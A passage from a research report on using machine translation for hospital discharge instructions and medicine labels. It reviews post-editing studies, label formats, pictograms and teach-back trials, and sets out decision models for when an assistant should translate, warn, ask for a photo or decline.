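| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar, but less complete and less fluent |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Better |
| Average | 7.1 | 16.8 | |

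Raters preferred the post-edited ChatGPT translation 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, they chose the unedited ChatGPT translation or had no preference. The quality improvements were modest. In Armenian, for example, the post-edited texts averaged 3.9 out of 5 and the professional ones 3.6.

Armenian was also the only language in which post-editing saved no significant time. ChatGPT's Armenian was so poor that the linguist had to rewrite much of it. The final version was still good, so an editor who takes enough time can repair a bad draft.

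The Somali results are harder to explain. ChatGPT's Somali drafts were also among its worst, yet editing them took only 3.9 minutes per text, less than half the time spent on the much better Spanish drafts. Somali was the only language in which raters didn't favour the post-edited version. They preferred it in 38.3% of cases and the professional version in 42.5%, a difference of only five choices out of 120 (six raters, 20 texts). They also judged the post-edited Somali less complete and less fluent than the professional version. The editor may have accepted too much of the draft. But the Arabic editing was even faster and didn't lead to the same problems, so the Somali times may just reflect one person's habits.

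The texts were short and came from a single hospital, and one company supplied all the linguists. The published scores are averages, so they don't show how many dangerous errors remained after editing. Briva-Iglesias adds that the time savings wouldn't surprise translation researchers, because post-editing is an established practice. The finding is still useful to hospitals because it shows that a required review needn't take as long as translating from scratch.

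### How reviewers come to trust a draft too much

Someone who translates from scratch has to read every source sentence, but an editor can approve a draft that makes sense without checking it against the source. This is risky because an error like "keep taking the kidney medicine" makes sense, and an editor who reads only the draft may not notice that a sentence is missing.

Experience can make review less careful. Martos and colleagues found errors in 7% of Spanish sections. At that rate, an editor would see about 13 sound sections for every faulty one and might reasonably start to skim. A manager who knows that post-editing takes seven minutes on average may start to schedule seven minutes for it. Brewster and colleagues warn that over-reliance on the draft could cancel out the benefits of review.

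The Seattle error rates show how careful a reviewer has to be. If the reviewer adds no new errors:

share of sections still faulty = machine's error rate × (1 − share of faulty sections the reviewer fixes)

In Somali, 92% of the machine-translated sections were faulty, compared with 13% of the professionals', so a reviewer would have to completely fix 86% of the machine's faulty sections (1 − 13/92) to match the professionals. The figure is 66% for Vietnamese and 62% for Chinese. The two rates were equal in Spanish, so completely fixing any faulty section would put the machine's version ahead.

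No one has measured how many such errors medical post-editors catch. A hospital could find out by planting known mistakes in practice documents and counting how many its reviewers correct.

Review also achieves little if the reviewer lacks the language, as at most of the Bronx pharmacies whose pharmacists checked Spanish labels.

### Whether review should be mandatory

HHS has required human review since before LLMs existed. According to Slator, an earlier version of HHS's policy accepted automated translation only if a qualified translator had checked and edited it. When HHS proposed the current wording in 2022, it wrote that every study it had reviewed showed error rates too high for real use.

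That is still a fair description of the evidence for Somali. Without a legal duty to review translations, a hospital short of money would be most tempted to skip review for the languages where translators are hardest to find, and machines often translate those languages worst.

The description is out of date for Spanish. Carreras Tartak and colleagues found no substandard translations among 100, and Briva-Iglesias cites an evaluation by Ray and colleagues that found GPT-4o's Spanish translations of children's instructions comparable to professional ones. The rule does not distinguish between the two languages.

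The main objection to mandatory review is that it can leave patients without a translation. Hospitals commonly wait days for one, which is too long for a patient going home tonight. The rule lets an unqualified adult interpret in an emergency until a qualified interpreter arrives, but it has no similar exception for written translations. A nurse who can't reach a translator may therefore hand over the instructions in English. Giving the patient only English may also break the rule, but an unreviewed translation leaves written evidence, so a cautious hospital may well prefer to give no translation.

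The family may then photograph the English sheet and translate it at home. They would end up with the unreviewed machine translation that the rule was supposed to prevent, made from English that no nurse had tidied. This seems to me the strongest objection to the rule as written.

Kokorelias and colleagues propose a looser standard that would let hospitals use AI for routine discharge instructions if a clinician or other staff member verifies the translation and the patient explains the instructions back, with a bilingual check "if feasible". Professional interpreters would still handle consent, complex diagnoses and other sensitive conversations. The verification is the weak point, because a nurse who can't read Somali can confirm little more than that the right language was selected. An American hospital that relied on such a check for dosing instructions would also break the federal rule.

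Hospitals can avoid much of the delay without changing the law. Most of the instructions in the Seattle trial contained only template text, and a translator can review a template once so that every later patient can have it immediately. For the rest, a qualified interpreter can read the instructions to the family by phone before they leave, and the hospital can provide the written translation later.

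Post-editing should help as well, and by more than the ten minutes it saves per text. Suppose three requests an hour reach a single translator at random. In the simplest model of a queue:

average hours from request to finished text = 1 ÷ (texts the translator can finish per hour − requests per hour)

The translator takes 16.8 minutes to translate each text from scratch and can finish 3.57 texts an hour, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.57 = 1.75 hours. Post-editing takes 7.1 minutes each, which raises that to 8.45 an hour and cuts the average wait to 11 minutes. Real requests are longer and less regular, so these numbers are only an illustration. They also assume a translator is on duty. If the hospital first has to find someone who reads Somali, faster editing won't help much.

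HHS could also extend its emergency exception to written text. The hospital would give the family the machine translation immediately, marked as unreviewed. It would then send a corrected copy, and phone the family if a correction changed a dose or a warning. The current rule sets no deadline for the review, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that it can wait until the patient has left.

For Spanish, such an exception would probably do more good than harm, since families would otherwise likely have only an English sheet for days. For Somali, it could send families home with instructions that are wrong in most sections. An interpreter on the phone would be much safer.

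### Handing a translation to a reviewer

An assistant can't review its own work in the sense the rule requires, but it can make the reviewer's job easier and over-trust less likely. When the nurse is ready to send a draft to the hospital's translator, the assistant should set the two texts side by side, one instruction per numbered line, so that a missing line leaves a visible gap:

| Line | English | Spanish draft | Note |
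|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold the kidney medicine until you see the kidney doctor. | No tome la medicina para los riñones hasta que vea al médico de los riñones. | "Hold" translated as "do not take". Nurse to confirm. |
| 2 | Take acetaminophen 500 mg every 6 hours if needed for pain. | Tome 500 mg de acetaminofén cada 6 horas si tiene dolor. | Nothing doubtful found. Check the drug, dose and interval. |
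| 3 | Come back for nausea vomiting. | Regrese si tiene náuseas o vómitos. | The English could mean "and" or "or". Nurse to decide. |

Lines 1 and 3 contain questions about what the English means, which the translator can't answer. The assistant should ask the nurse before sending anything, or the draft will come back with the translator's guess in it.

Line 2 has a note even though the assistant found nothing wrong with it. If only doubtful lines had notes, the reviewer might assume the others had already been checked, even though the assistant can easily miss a wrong dose. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't add a general remark that the draft looks accurate. The reviewer should read each English line before its translation, so that the translation doesn't influence how they understand the English.

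The hospital should keep the machine's draft and the corrected version, and record which tool produced the draft, as Kokorelias and colleagues recommend. If an error later harms a patient, the record will show whether it came from the source, the machine or the editor. It will also show which phrases the machine repeatedly mistranslates.

A parent who asks for a translation of a child's syrup label has no translation department to check it, so the assistant has to name someone who can. This is usually a pharmacist in the country where the parent bought the medicine, who can read the label but may not speak the parent's language. The assistant can write a question in both languages for the parent to show the pharmacist. An open question is safer than a leading one, because a hurried pharmacist might say yes to "Is the dose 5 ml?" without checking. Asking "How much should a child of 12 kg take,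 and how often?" gets an independent answer that the parent can compare with the translation. The parent can also ask the pharmacist to write the numbers down.

If the parent has brought the bottle home, a local pharmacist may be unable to read the label. The pharmacist can often identify the medicine from the active ingredient and strength, copied exactly as printed, but only someone who reads both languages can check the rest of the translation.

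A patient in the United States who can't read an English discharge sheet can go back to the hospital for help. The Section 1557 rules require discharge papers to come with a notice that language help is available, in English and at least 15 other languages common in the state. Many patients won't have noticed it, so the assistant can tell them that the help is free and draft a request in English for an interpreter or a written translation. It shouldn't suggest that a bilingual child explain the instructions, because the rules forbid hospitals to rely on children as interpreters except briefly in an emergency.

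## Formats that reduced misunderstanding and dosing mistakes

A correct translation can still lead to a wrong dose. A parent giving a child syrup has to understand the instruction, remember it later and fill a syringe to the right mark. Researchers have tested several ways to prevent these mistakes, including pictures, fixed times of day and bilingual labels, mostly using text that people had written and translated in advance.

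### Four outcomes

Studies of patient instructions measure four things. Translation quality is how faithfully the translation keeps the meaning of the source. Comprehension is whether the reader can explain the instruction. Correct action is whether the reader follows it correctly, such as by measuring 5 ml. Injury is whether anyone is harmed.

An accurate translation doesn't guarantee that patients will understand a label or follow it. Kong and colleagues, for example, rated the accuracy and potential harm of ChatGPT-4's translations. Those ratings don't measure what patients would have understood or done. Patients may also understand a label and still skip the medicine because of its cost or side effects.

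### Pictures and practice with the syringe

The largest effect on measured doses comes from Yin, Dreyer and van Schaick (2008), in *Randomized controlled trial of a pictogram-based intervention*. They gave some caregivers of young children an instruction sheet with pictograms, simple drawings that stand for an instruction. Staff also used teach-back, asking the caregiver to repeat the instruction in their own words and explaining again if something was wrong.

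The researchers then observed the doses and counted any that were more than 20% off as errors. For a 5 ml dose, that means less than 4 ml or more than 6 ml. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reports that with daily medicines, 5.4% of the caregivers who got the pictures made an error, compared with 47.8% of the others. With medicines taken as needed, the figures were 15.6% and 40.0%.

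Ordinary clinics may not match this result. In *Effectiveness of a Low Literacy, Pictographic Tool*, a thesis on the same instruction sheet, Sanchez notes that the 2008 trial took place under ideal conditions.

Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, tested a similar package at an American children's hospital. They randomly assigned 198 caregivers to standard counselling alone or with an extra session of about five minutes on average. In the session, staff went through a sheet with a picture of the right syringe for the dose, used teach-back, demonstrated how to measure the dose and had the caregiver measure it too.

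Two or three days later, the caregivers filled a syringe at home and sent a photo of it. Two staff members read the dose from each photo without knowing which group the caregiver was in. They found an error in 30.4% of the photos from caregivers who had the session and 54.2% of the others.

Any measurable difference from the prescription counted as an error, so most of these errors were tiny. The average error was 1.0% with the session and 3.3% without it, or about 0.05 ml and 0.17 ml on a 5 ml dose. By the 2008 trial's 20% standard, nobody who had the session made an error, and the largest error in the other group was 22.4%. Errors above 10% are a better guide to the benefit. Two of the 79 caregivers who had the session made an error that large, compared with nine of the 72 who didn't, so staff would have to teach about ten caregivers to prevent one such error.

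Only 27 of the 198 caregivers spoke Spanish, and 19 of them were in the group without the session, so the trial shows little about how well the package works in Spanish.

The units on the label matter too. *Pictograms, units and dosing tools, and parent medication errors* (Yin, Parker and Sanders, 2017) was a randomised trial in which parents measured liquid doses. According to a review, *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels*, 29.3% of the parents measured more than twice the correct dose at least once. These errors were more common when the instructions had no pictograms, or when the label and measuring tool gave teaspoons as well as millilitres.

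A more dramatic result from India is hard to use. In *Can use of pictograms reduce liquid medication administration errors by mothers?* (Patidar, Mathur and Pathak, 2021), 310 mothers measured paracetamol from spoken instructions, then again with a drawing added. For the smallest dose, errors fell from 60% to 48% according to the abstract, but to 12% according to the results table. All the mothers also saw the drawing second, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

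### What teach-back adds

Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials of teach-back with 1,299 caregivers. They have moderate confidence that programmes using teach-back improve dosing, but nearly all of the programmes also included pictures, demonstrations or other help.

One trial came close to testing teach-back on its own. All 85 caregivers saw a visual guide to the right amount of fluoride toothpaste for a small child, and some also did teach-back. The teach-back group's amounts were closer to the ideal, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (P = .40). In a small diabetes trial, teach-back worked better than routine education but wasn't clearly better than a multimedia course. Much of the benefit in the dosing trials may therefore have come from the pictures, the syringe or the extra attention.

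Another trial in the review tested caregivers' comprehension two or three days after a visit to a children's emergency department. Of those who received teach-back with other help, 25 of 35 (71%) could name a safe dose of a liquid painkiller, compared with 28 of 62 (45%) who received standard care. But the researchers had lost touch with 31 of the 66 caregivers in the first group and 21 of the 83 in the second. If all of those caregivers had answered wrongly, the shares would have been nearly equal, at 38% and 34%.

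An assistant can easily imitate teach-back by asking, "How much will you give, and when?" This would catch a parent who had misread the translation. It wouldn't catch a mistranslation, because a parent who has been told 15 ml instead of 5 ml will correctly repeat 15 ml. A picture of a syringe filled to the 15 ml line would have the same problem. Roughly:

P(correct dose) = P(correct translation) × P(correct measuring, given a correct translation)

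If the second probability rose from 52.2% to 94.6%, as it did for daily medicines in the 2008 trial, the chance of a correct dose would also rise. It would go from 49% to 88% at the 7% error rate of Seattle's Spanish machine translations, but only from 4% to 8% at the 92% error rate of the Somali ones. The Seattle rates are for whole passages, not just doses, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a better format still helps most when the translation is already good.

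### Misread pictograms

People can misread pictures as well as words. The Straits Times' *Feedback from the elderly on pictograms* (2019) reports that a patient in Singapore mistook the "night" symbol for the national flag, which has a crescent moon and stars. Another thought the "do not drive" symbol meant "Do not park your car here."

*Validation of pharmaceutical pictograms among older adults with limited English proficiency* describes how researchers there also tested 52 international medicine pictograms on 250 older people with limited English. Each person saw 11, so about 53 people judged each pictogram. A pictogram passed if about two thirds of those people understood it, and most failed.

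Locally designed pictograms may do better. In *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers*, Dowse, Okeyo and colleagues (2023) tested ten such pictograms on 90 isiXhosa-speaking adults in South Africa, who understood an average of 7.9. The two studies used different drawings and meanings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Pictograms are most dangerous when people mistake a warning for an instruction. In *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, the picture for "this medicine may cause bleeding" showed a drop of blood under a nose. Many people thought it meant they should apply the medicine through the nose. An assistant that adds a pictogram should write the instruction in words beside it.

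### Labels that give the time of day

"Take 1 pill in the morning and 1 pill at bedtime" is easier to follow than "take one tablet twice daily" because the reader doesn't have to work out when to take each pill. The Universal Medication Schedule, a standard for pharmacy labels, uses four times of day (morning, noon, evening and bedtime). It also writes numbers as digits and puts each dose on its own line.

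In 2012, Bailey and colleagues tested instructions of this kind, translated in advance, with 202 adults who had limited English and between them spoke five other languages. Participants used a tray to show when they would take a medicine over a full day, then did the same for five medicines together (described in Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021, *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*).

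People with the new instructions did significantly better than those with standard ones, both in placing the doses correctly and in combining the five medicines into a workable daily schedule. The prescriptions were hypothetical, so the study measured comprehension and not what people did at home. The new instructions also used plainer words, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the times of day.

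*A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*, a 2016 trial by Wolf, Davis and colleagues, tested labels with these times on real prescriptions. The researchers randomly assigned 845 English- and Spanish-speaking patients in Virginia to the new label or a standard one. They asked patients how many pills they took at a time, at what hours and how many in a day. After nine months, 85.9% of patients with the new label got all of this right for all their medicines, compared with 77.4% of those with the standard label.

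The improvement was significant among English speakers (odds ratio 2.21, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.31) but not among Spanish speakers (1.19, 0.63 to 2.24). If the label worked equally well in both languages, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the label works less well in Spanish.

The new label didn't improve adherence overall. At nine months, about 81% of all patients could state their schedule correctly, and about 83% said they were taking their medicines as prescribed, but by the researchers' pill counts only 31% had. Pill counts are imperfect, but the gap is a good reason not to treat comprehension or self-reports as proof of correct use. In a smaller trial with Latino patients, *Improving medication understanding among Latinos through illustrated medication lists* (2014), the lists also improved understanding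 but not self-reported adherence.

### Bilingual labels and standard discharge sheets

A bilingual label lets the patient read the instruction and a pharmacist check it. Malhotra, Bautista and colleagues found in *Bilingual Text With or Without Pictograms Improves Elderly Singaporeans' Understanding* that bilingual medicine labels improved comprehension, with or without pictograms. It is less clear whether these labels change what people take. SingHealth's *Impact of Bilingual Prescription Medication Labels Among Elderly Singaporeans* describes a planned 40-patient pilot that would have measured adherence, but the trial register lists it as withdrawn.

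*Provision of Bilingual Dispensing Labels to Non-Native English Speakers*, a British study, found that patients valued bilingual pharmacy labels. The study relied on patients' own reports of what they understood, and nobody formally validated the translations.

*Impact of standardized, language-concordant hospital discharge instructions on postdischarge medication questions* (Khoong, Sherwin and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of discharge instructions. A San Francisco hospital introduced a standard sheet in English in March 2018 and bilingual Spanish and Chinese versions that August. An automated phone call 72 hours after discharge asked patients if they had questions about their medicines. The researchers compared the answers of 4,013 patients before and after the change, allowing for the existing trend.

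| Preferred language | Change in the probability of having questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| English | Down 2.9 percentage points | No |
| Spanish | Down 5.6 points | No |
| Chinese | Down 10.9 points | Yes |

Before the change, Chinese-speaking patients were more likely than English-speaking ones to have questions, and afterwards that gap closed. Only 197 patients preferred Spanish, so the study could have missed a real improvement among them.

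Whether patients have questions is an indirect measure of comprehension. As Khoong and colleagues acknowledge, fewer questions aren't necessarily better, since a patient who has misunderstood the sheet may have none. The hospital also changed the layout and language together for these patients. In a pilot reported in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, patients understood standardised instructions better than clinicians' free text, which suggests that layout alone can help. Different clinicians treated many of the patients in the pilot's two phases, which may explain some of the difference.

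### Whether any format prevents injuries

None of the label or discharge-sheet studies above counted injuries. The closest evidence in Şenol and colleagues' review is a trial with 398 participants that added asthma education with teach-back to an existing programme. The odds of a child going to hospital for asthma were 64% lower with the extra education. The extra education was a whole course on managing the disease, so the result can't be attributed to the format of an instruction. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on asthma care visits as very low.

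Another hospital project gave Spanish-speaking families standard emergency discharge instructions and videos. *Advancing Equity in Emergency Department Discharge Communication for Spanish-Speaking Families* reports that the gap in communication closed, but return visits didn't change.

Injuries are hard to study because they are rare. Suppose a confusing label led to an injury in one family in 100, and a better format halved that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 families in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than took part in any of the trials above.

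### Prepared phrases

A prepared phrase is a sentence that people have translated and checked in advance, so a system only has to select it. Phrase apps for medical consultations and many pharmacy labels use prepared phrases. The California Code of Regulations required the state's pharmacy board to publish standard directions in at least five languages besides English by October 2011.

The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*, a set of 15 sentences for taking pills, each translated into Chinese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Researchers tested the translations with speakers of those languages who had limited English.

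If a nurse selects "Take 1 pill at bedtime", someone who reads both languages has already confirmed what the Korean means, so the nurse only has to check that the English is right for this patient.

But the set covers only one to three pills at a time on five daily schedules, with the same number at each dose. It has nothing for syrups, half tablets or medicines taken only when needed, so it wouldn't help the parent with the fever syrup. When no phrase fits, a system should report that and fall back on an ordinary translation with the usual checks, because picking the nearest phrase could turn an as-needed dose into a daily one.

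Longer texts need blanks for details such as medicines and symptoms. The San Francisco sheets contain fixed lines in both languages, such as "Please STOP taking", followed by a space for the medicine. The Chinese line about returning to hospital puts the space for symptoms directly before the instruction to seek care, so the symptoms can't be linked to a routine visit by mistake, as they were in Google Translate's version. The text clinicians type into the blanks may still need translating.

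Errors can also enter after a translation has been checked. On AHRQ's web page, the Vietnamese letters are garbled, so *Uống 1 viên* ("Take 1 pill") appears as "U6ng 1 viên", with a stray 6 just before the dose. A Vietnamese reader would probably spot the error, but a pharmacist who pasted the line onto a label might not. Someone who reads the language should check the phrase as it will appear on the printed label or screen. AHRQ advises pharmacists to confirm every translation, and its suitability for the patient, before using it.

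### Allergy cards

An allergy card is a prepared phrase that a traveller can carry. Allergy UK sells cards in 35 languages covering up to 200 allergens. The cards include an allergy alert, a request for help in an emergency, and a message telling restaurant staff that the food must be free from the allergen.

Allergy UK recommends the cards but doesn't cite any test of whether they prevent reactions or whether kitchen staff understand them. The case for them is an inference. The traveller has to communicate the same few facts at every meal, so it makes sense to have them translated well once. A card doesn't help the traveller understand what staff say in reply or find out whether the kitchen uses a separate pan. The assistant can translate the reply, and can suggest showing a card when it handles the language pair badly.

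### One prescription line, rewritten

Suppose a Spanish-speaking patient photographs this American label: "METFORMIN 500 MG TABLETS. Take two tablets by mouth with breakfast and one tablet with your evening meal." The assistant can copy the first line exactly, add "(metformina)" after it, and arrange the directions as a schedule:

| Spanish schedule | Words on the label |
|---|---|
| Con el desayuno: tome 2 tabletas por la boca | "Take two tablets by mouth with breakfast" |
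| Al mediodía: 0 | – |
| Con la cena: tome 1 tableta por la boca | "and one tablet with your evening meal" |
| Al acostarse: 0 | – |

A pharmacist who reads no Spanish can still compare the digits in the patient's table with the English. The zeros for noon and bedtime show that the assistant hasn't left out a dose.

This label already ties each dose to a meal. If it read "Take one tablet twice daily", morning and bedtime would be a reasonable guess, but choosing them would be a treatment decision. The assistant should instead write "2 times a day" and suggest asking the pharmacist which times are best. It should never turn "every 6 hours if needed" into a fixed schedule.

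Maghroudi and colleagues describe a study of 511 Saudi patients in which labels with Arabic text and English numbers caused misunderstandings. The digit for five used in much of the Arab world, ٥, looks like a Western zero. For a reader who uses digits like ٥, the assistant can write the dose in those digits and show the label's original digits beside it.

Each feature of the example has a different level of support:

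| Feature | Support |
|---|---|
| Doses tied to times of day | Trials found better comprehension, but no overall gain in adherence |
| Digits, and one line per dose | Both were part of the label in the 2016 trial, which didn't test them separately |
| Original text beside the translation | The Singapore study found that bilingual labels improved comprehension; matching the text line by line is an inference |
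| Drug name copied exactly | An American labelling standard requires the English name, for emergency staff; this isn't trial evidence |
| Zeros for times without a dose | Inference |
| Schedule written by an AI assistant | Inference, since people prepared the schedules in these trials |

The standard comes from USP, which sets quality standards for American medicines, and is summarised in Wisconsin Literacy's *Guidelines for Medication Container Labels*. *Development of a Patient-Centered Bilingual Prescription Drug Label* (2013) contains the published design closest to the example, which also puts the doses in a table with four times of day. Its developers refined it through focus groups and interviews with 57 patients and pharmacists, not through a trial.

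For a syrup, the schedule should give the dose in millilitres if the label does, and say which line on the syringe to fill to. The parent could then send a photo of the filled syringe before giving the medicine, as caregivers in the 2024 trial did for the researchers. The two trained staff members in that trial disagreed on the exact dose in 7% of the photos, so an assistant's ability to read a syringe would need testing before a parent relied on it.

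## Choosing between translating, warning, asking and declining

An assistant that has read a label and drafted a translation still has to decide what to show the reader. A 7% chance of a harmful error might be acceptable for storage instructions but far too high for a child's dose. Simple arithmetic shows which facts the decision depends on. The values used here for good and bad outcomes are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

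### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a correct translation is worth B to the reader, acting on a harmful error costs H, and declining is worth zero. If p is the probability of a harmful error:

value of translating = (1 − p) × B − p × H

This is positive when p is below B ÷ (B + H). If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit (B = 1, H = 9), p must be below 10%.

The acceptable probability of error depends heavily on what the text is about. If a mistranslated storage instruction for a syrup does no more harm than a correct one does good, the assistant can translate it with an error probability of up to 50%. If a mistranslated dose does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the limit is 1%. The assistant may therefore need to treat two lines of the same label differently.

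With H = 9, the 7% error rate of Seattle's Spanish machine translations gives a value of 0.93 − 0.63 = 0.30, so translating is better than declining. The 41% rate for Vietnamese gives 0.59 − 3.69 = −3.10, so translating is worse than declining. These rates include errors that would only delay care, so counting the full harm for every error makes translation look somewhat worse than it is.

### When a warning is worth its cost

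A warning takes up some of the reader's time and attention, which costs k. In return, it may lead readers to catch a share c of the harmful errors before they act on them:

value with a warning = (1 − p) × B − p × (1 − c) × H − k

With k = 0.1 and the Vietnamese error rate, this is 0.59 − 3.69 × (1 − c) − 0.1, which is positive only if c is above about 87%.

Few readers could do that. In the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, even the physicians, who could compare the source with a back-translation, rejected six of the risky translations only 87% of the time on average. The museum visitors who knew no Spanish didn't notice the errors at all.

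People may not learn from experience either. Xiao and colleagues told visitors after each choice whether it was right, and being misled by an error made them reconsider using the tool. A parent who gives too little fever syrup may never get that feedback, because the fever just seems hard to bring down.

At low error rates, the assistant has to compare the warning with a plain translation, and the warning is better only if c is above k ÷ (p × H). That threshold is 16% at the Spanish error rate. At an error rate of 1%, a warning isn't worth adding even if readers catch every mistake.

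So far, the formula assumes that the warning doesn't make readers reject correct translations. Suppose instead that a vague warning makes them reject the same share, c, of good and bad translations:

value with a vague warning = (1 − c) × value of translating − k

A warning that doesn't help readers tell good translations from bad ones is never the best choice. If translating without a warning would do more good than harm, adding a vague one reduces the benefit. If translating would do more harm than good, the warning doesn't change that, and declining would be better.

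Repetition weakens warnings. If a specific warning led people to catch half of the errors, it would add 0.63 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.215 to the value of a Spanish translation. If people grew used to it and caught only 10%, it would subtract 0.037. That is a good reason to explain the limits of machine translation once, when someone first photographs a label, and to give later warnings only for specific doubts.

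### When declining has a cost

Declining is rarely worth exactly zero. A parent in a pharmacy can show the bottle to a pharmacist and may lose only a few minutes, while a patient alone at night may miss a dose or take the wrong one. If declining is worth V, the assistant should translate when p is below (B − V) ÷ (B + H), so a negative V raises the limit.

The table uses B = 1, H = 9 and k = 0.1. Its last two columns give the share of errors that a warning would have to help readers catch for translating to be better than declining.

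| If the assistant declines | Value of declining | Error limit for a plain translation | Share to catch at a 41% error rate | Share to catch at a 92% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist soon explains the label | +0.5 | 5% | Impossible | Impossible |
| The reader does without, at no cost | 0 | 10% | 87% | Impossible |
| The reader misses a few doses | −1 | 20% | 60% | 88% |
| The illness gets worse | −3 | 40% | 5% | 64% |
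| The illness becomes dangerous | −5 | 60% | None | 40% |

At the Somali error rate of 92%, a plain translation is better than declining only if the harm from declining is above 8.2, almost as high as the harm from acting on a harmful error. An unreliable translation can therefore be worse than none, even when having none is dangerous.

Without a translation from the assistant, the reader will sometimes guess or paste the text into another app. If that alternative goes wrong with probability q and has the same benefits and harms, the assistant should translate whenever p is below q, whatever the values of B and H. It makes no sense to refuse because a translation might be wrong if the reader will then rely on something more likely to be wrong.

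The same model applies to asking for a photo. If a clear photo would remove the doubt and asking for one reduces the benefit by a, asking is worth B − a. That is better than translating straight away when p is above a ÷ (B + H), or 1% if a is 0.1, so even slight doubt about a blurred dose justifies asking for another photo. A clearer photo doesn't help if the doubt is about the assistant's Somali.

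### Why the error probability is rarely known

An assistant can't look up p for the request it is handling. The published rates apply to specific systems, which developers replace quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol became available in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that OpenAI plans to retire it there on 23 December. That would give researchers less than six months to collect translations, have people rate them and publish the results.

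The model can change during a conversation. In March 2026, OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A parent could have had the front of a box translated by one model and the back by another.

Average error rates also hide differences between texts. In the 2019 Google Translate study, potentially harmful errors were about three times as common in Spanish sentences about medication as in Spanish sentences overall. The rate may be lower for a printed label than for a clinician's hurried notes, but there is little data to confirm this.

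A low limit is also hard to verify. If raters find no harmful errors in n translations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). It takes about 30 translations without a harmful error to show that the rate is below 10%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. The 100 Spanish documents in the Boston study are enough to support a 10% limit but not a 1% limit.

Automatic checks can help adjust the estimate for a particular text. In the experiment with physicians, half of the translations with the two lower quality estimation labels were risky, compared with 14% of those with the best label. Even 14% is above the 10% limit, though those sentences were unusually difficult.

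Because p is so uncertain, the assistant shouldn't calculate an expected value and follow it mechanically. But it can check whether the decision would change if p were, say, half or twice its best guess. For a Somali dosing schedule with an interpreter on the phone, the decision would stay the same.

### What developers publish about uncertainty

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong (OpenAI, 2025). The formulas give the same order if declining is worth zero. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than the next, so it is as consistent with a limit of 1% as with one of 50%. In an emergency, the ranking may be wrong, because giving no answer can do more harm than a hedged answer with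 a minor mistake.

OpenAI also advised its models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. It suggested everyday phrases such as "I think" and "It might be". Those phrases suit a single fact, but the reader of a ten-line label also needs to know which line is in doubt.

In one OpenAI example close to the parent's situation, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the approved answer, the model says the label is hard to make out and asks for the medicine's name. OpenAI rejected both a flat refusal and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen. In another example, glare hides part of a printed page, and the model asks the user to tilt the page or read it aloud. A parent with a label in an unfamiliar script can't read out the name or the text, so the assistant should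 ask for another photo.

When a request is unclear, OpenAI wanted models to attempt it and say what information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. It also suggested that models start work while asking their question, where possible. An assistant translating a label could ask for a better photo of the dose and translate the readable warnings while it waits.

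OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples are probably still a fair guide to the company's approach. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The blurry pill bottle has the same problem, since hardly anyone would defend guessing. A sharp photo of an ambiguous abbreviation in a language the model handles unevenly would be a harder case.

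Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision includes new guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. This guidance could matter a great deal for labels. If a parent mentioned a child's walnut allergy last week, the assistant should hedge its translation of *nuez*, even if the request is only "translate this".

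*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI aims for its models to understand what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. For a safety label, that aim supports adding a note beside an exact translation, but it would be a poor reason to change the translation itself. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the rulebook describes.

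Anthropic puts more weight on the downsides of declining. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and argues against help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind. It accepts that failing to help is sometimes justified despite the downsides. It also warns that a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help with emotional topics, could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person. An assistant that ends every translation with "consult your pharmacist" may be following a similar rule.

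According to Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic's standards of honesty include calibration. A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If assistants were calibrated about individual lines of a translation, p would be much easier to estimate. Some models confidently gave wrong answers when shown blurred photos, which suggests that assistants aren't yet calibrated.

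### What tests reward

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench scores models' replies in 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by physicians, and some of these criteria reward asking for missing context. Noticing that a dosing table is cropped is a related skill, but a model that is good at asking patients about unmentioned symptoms could still be bad at it.

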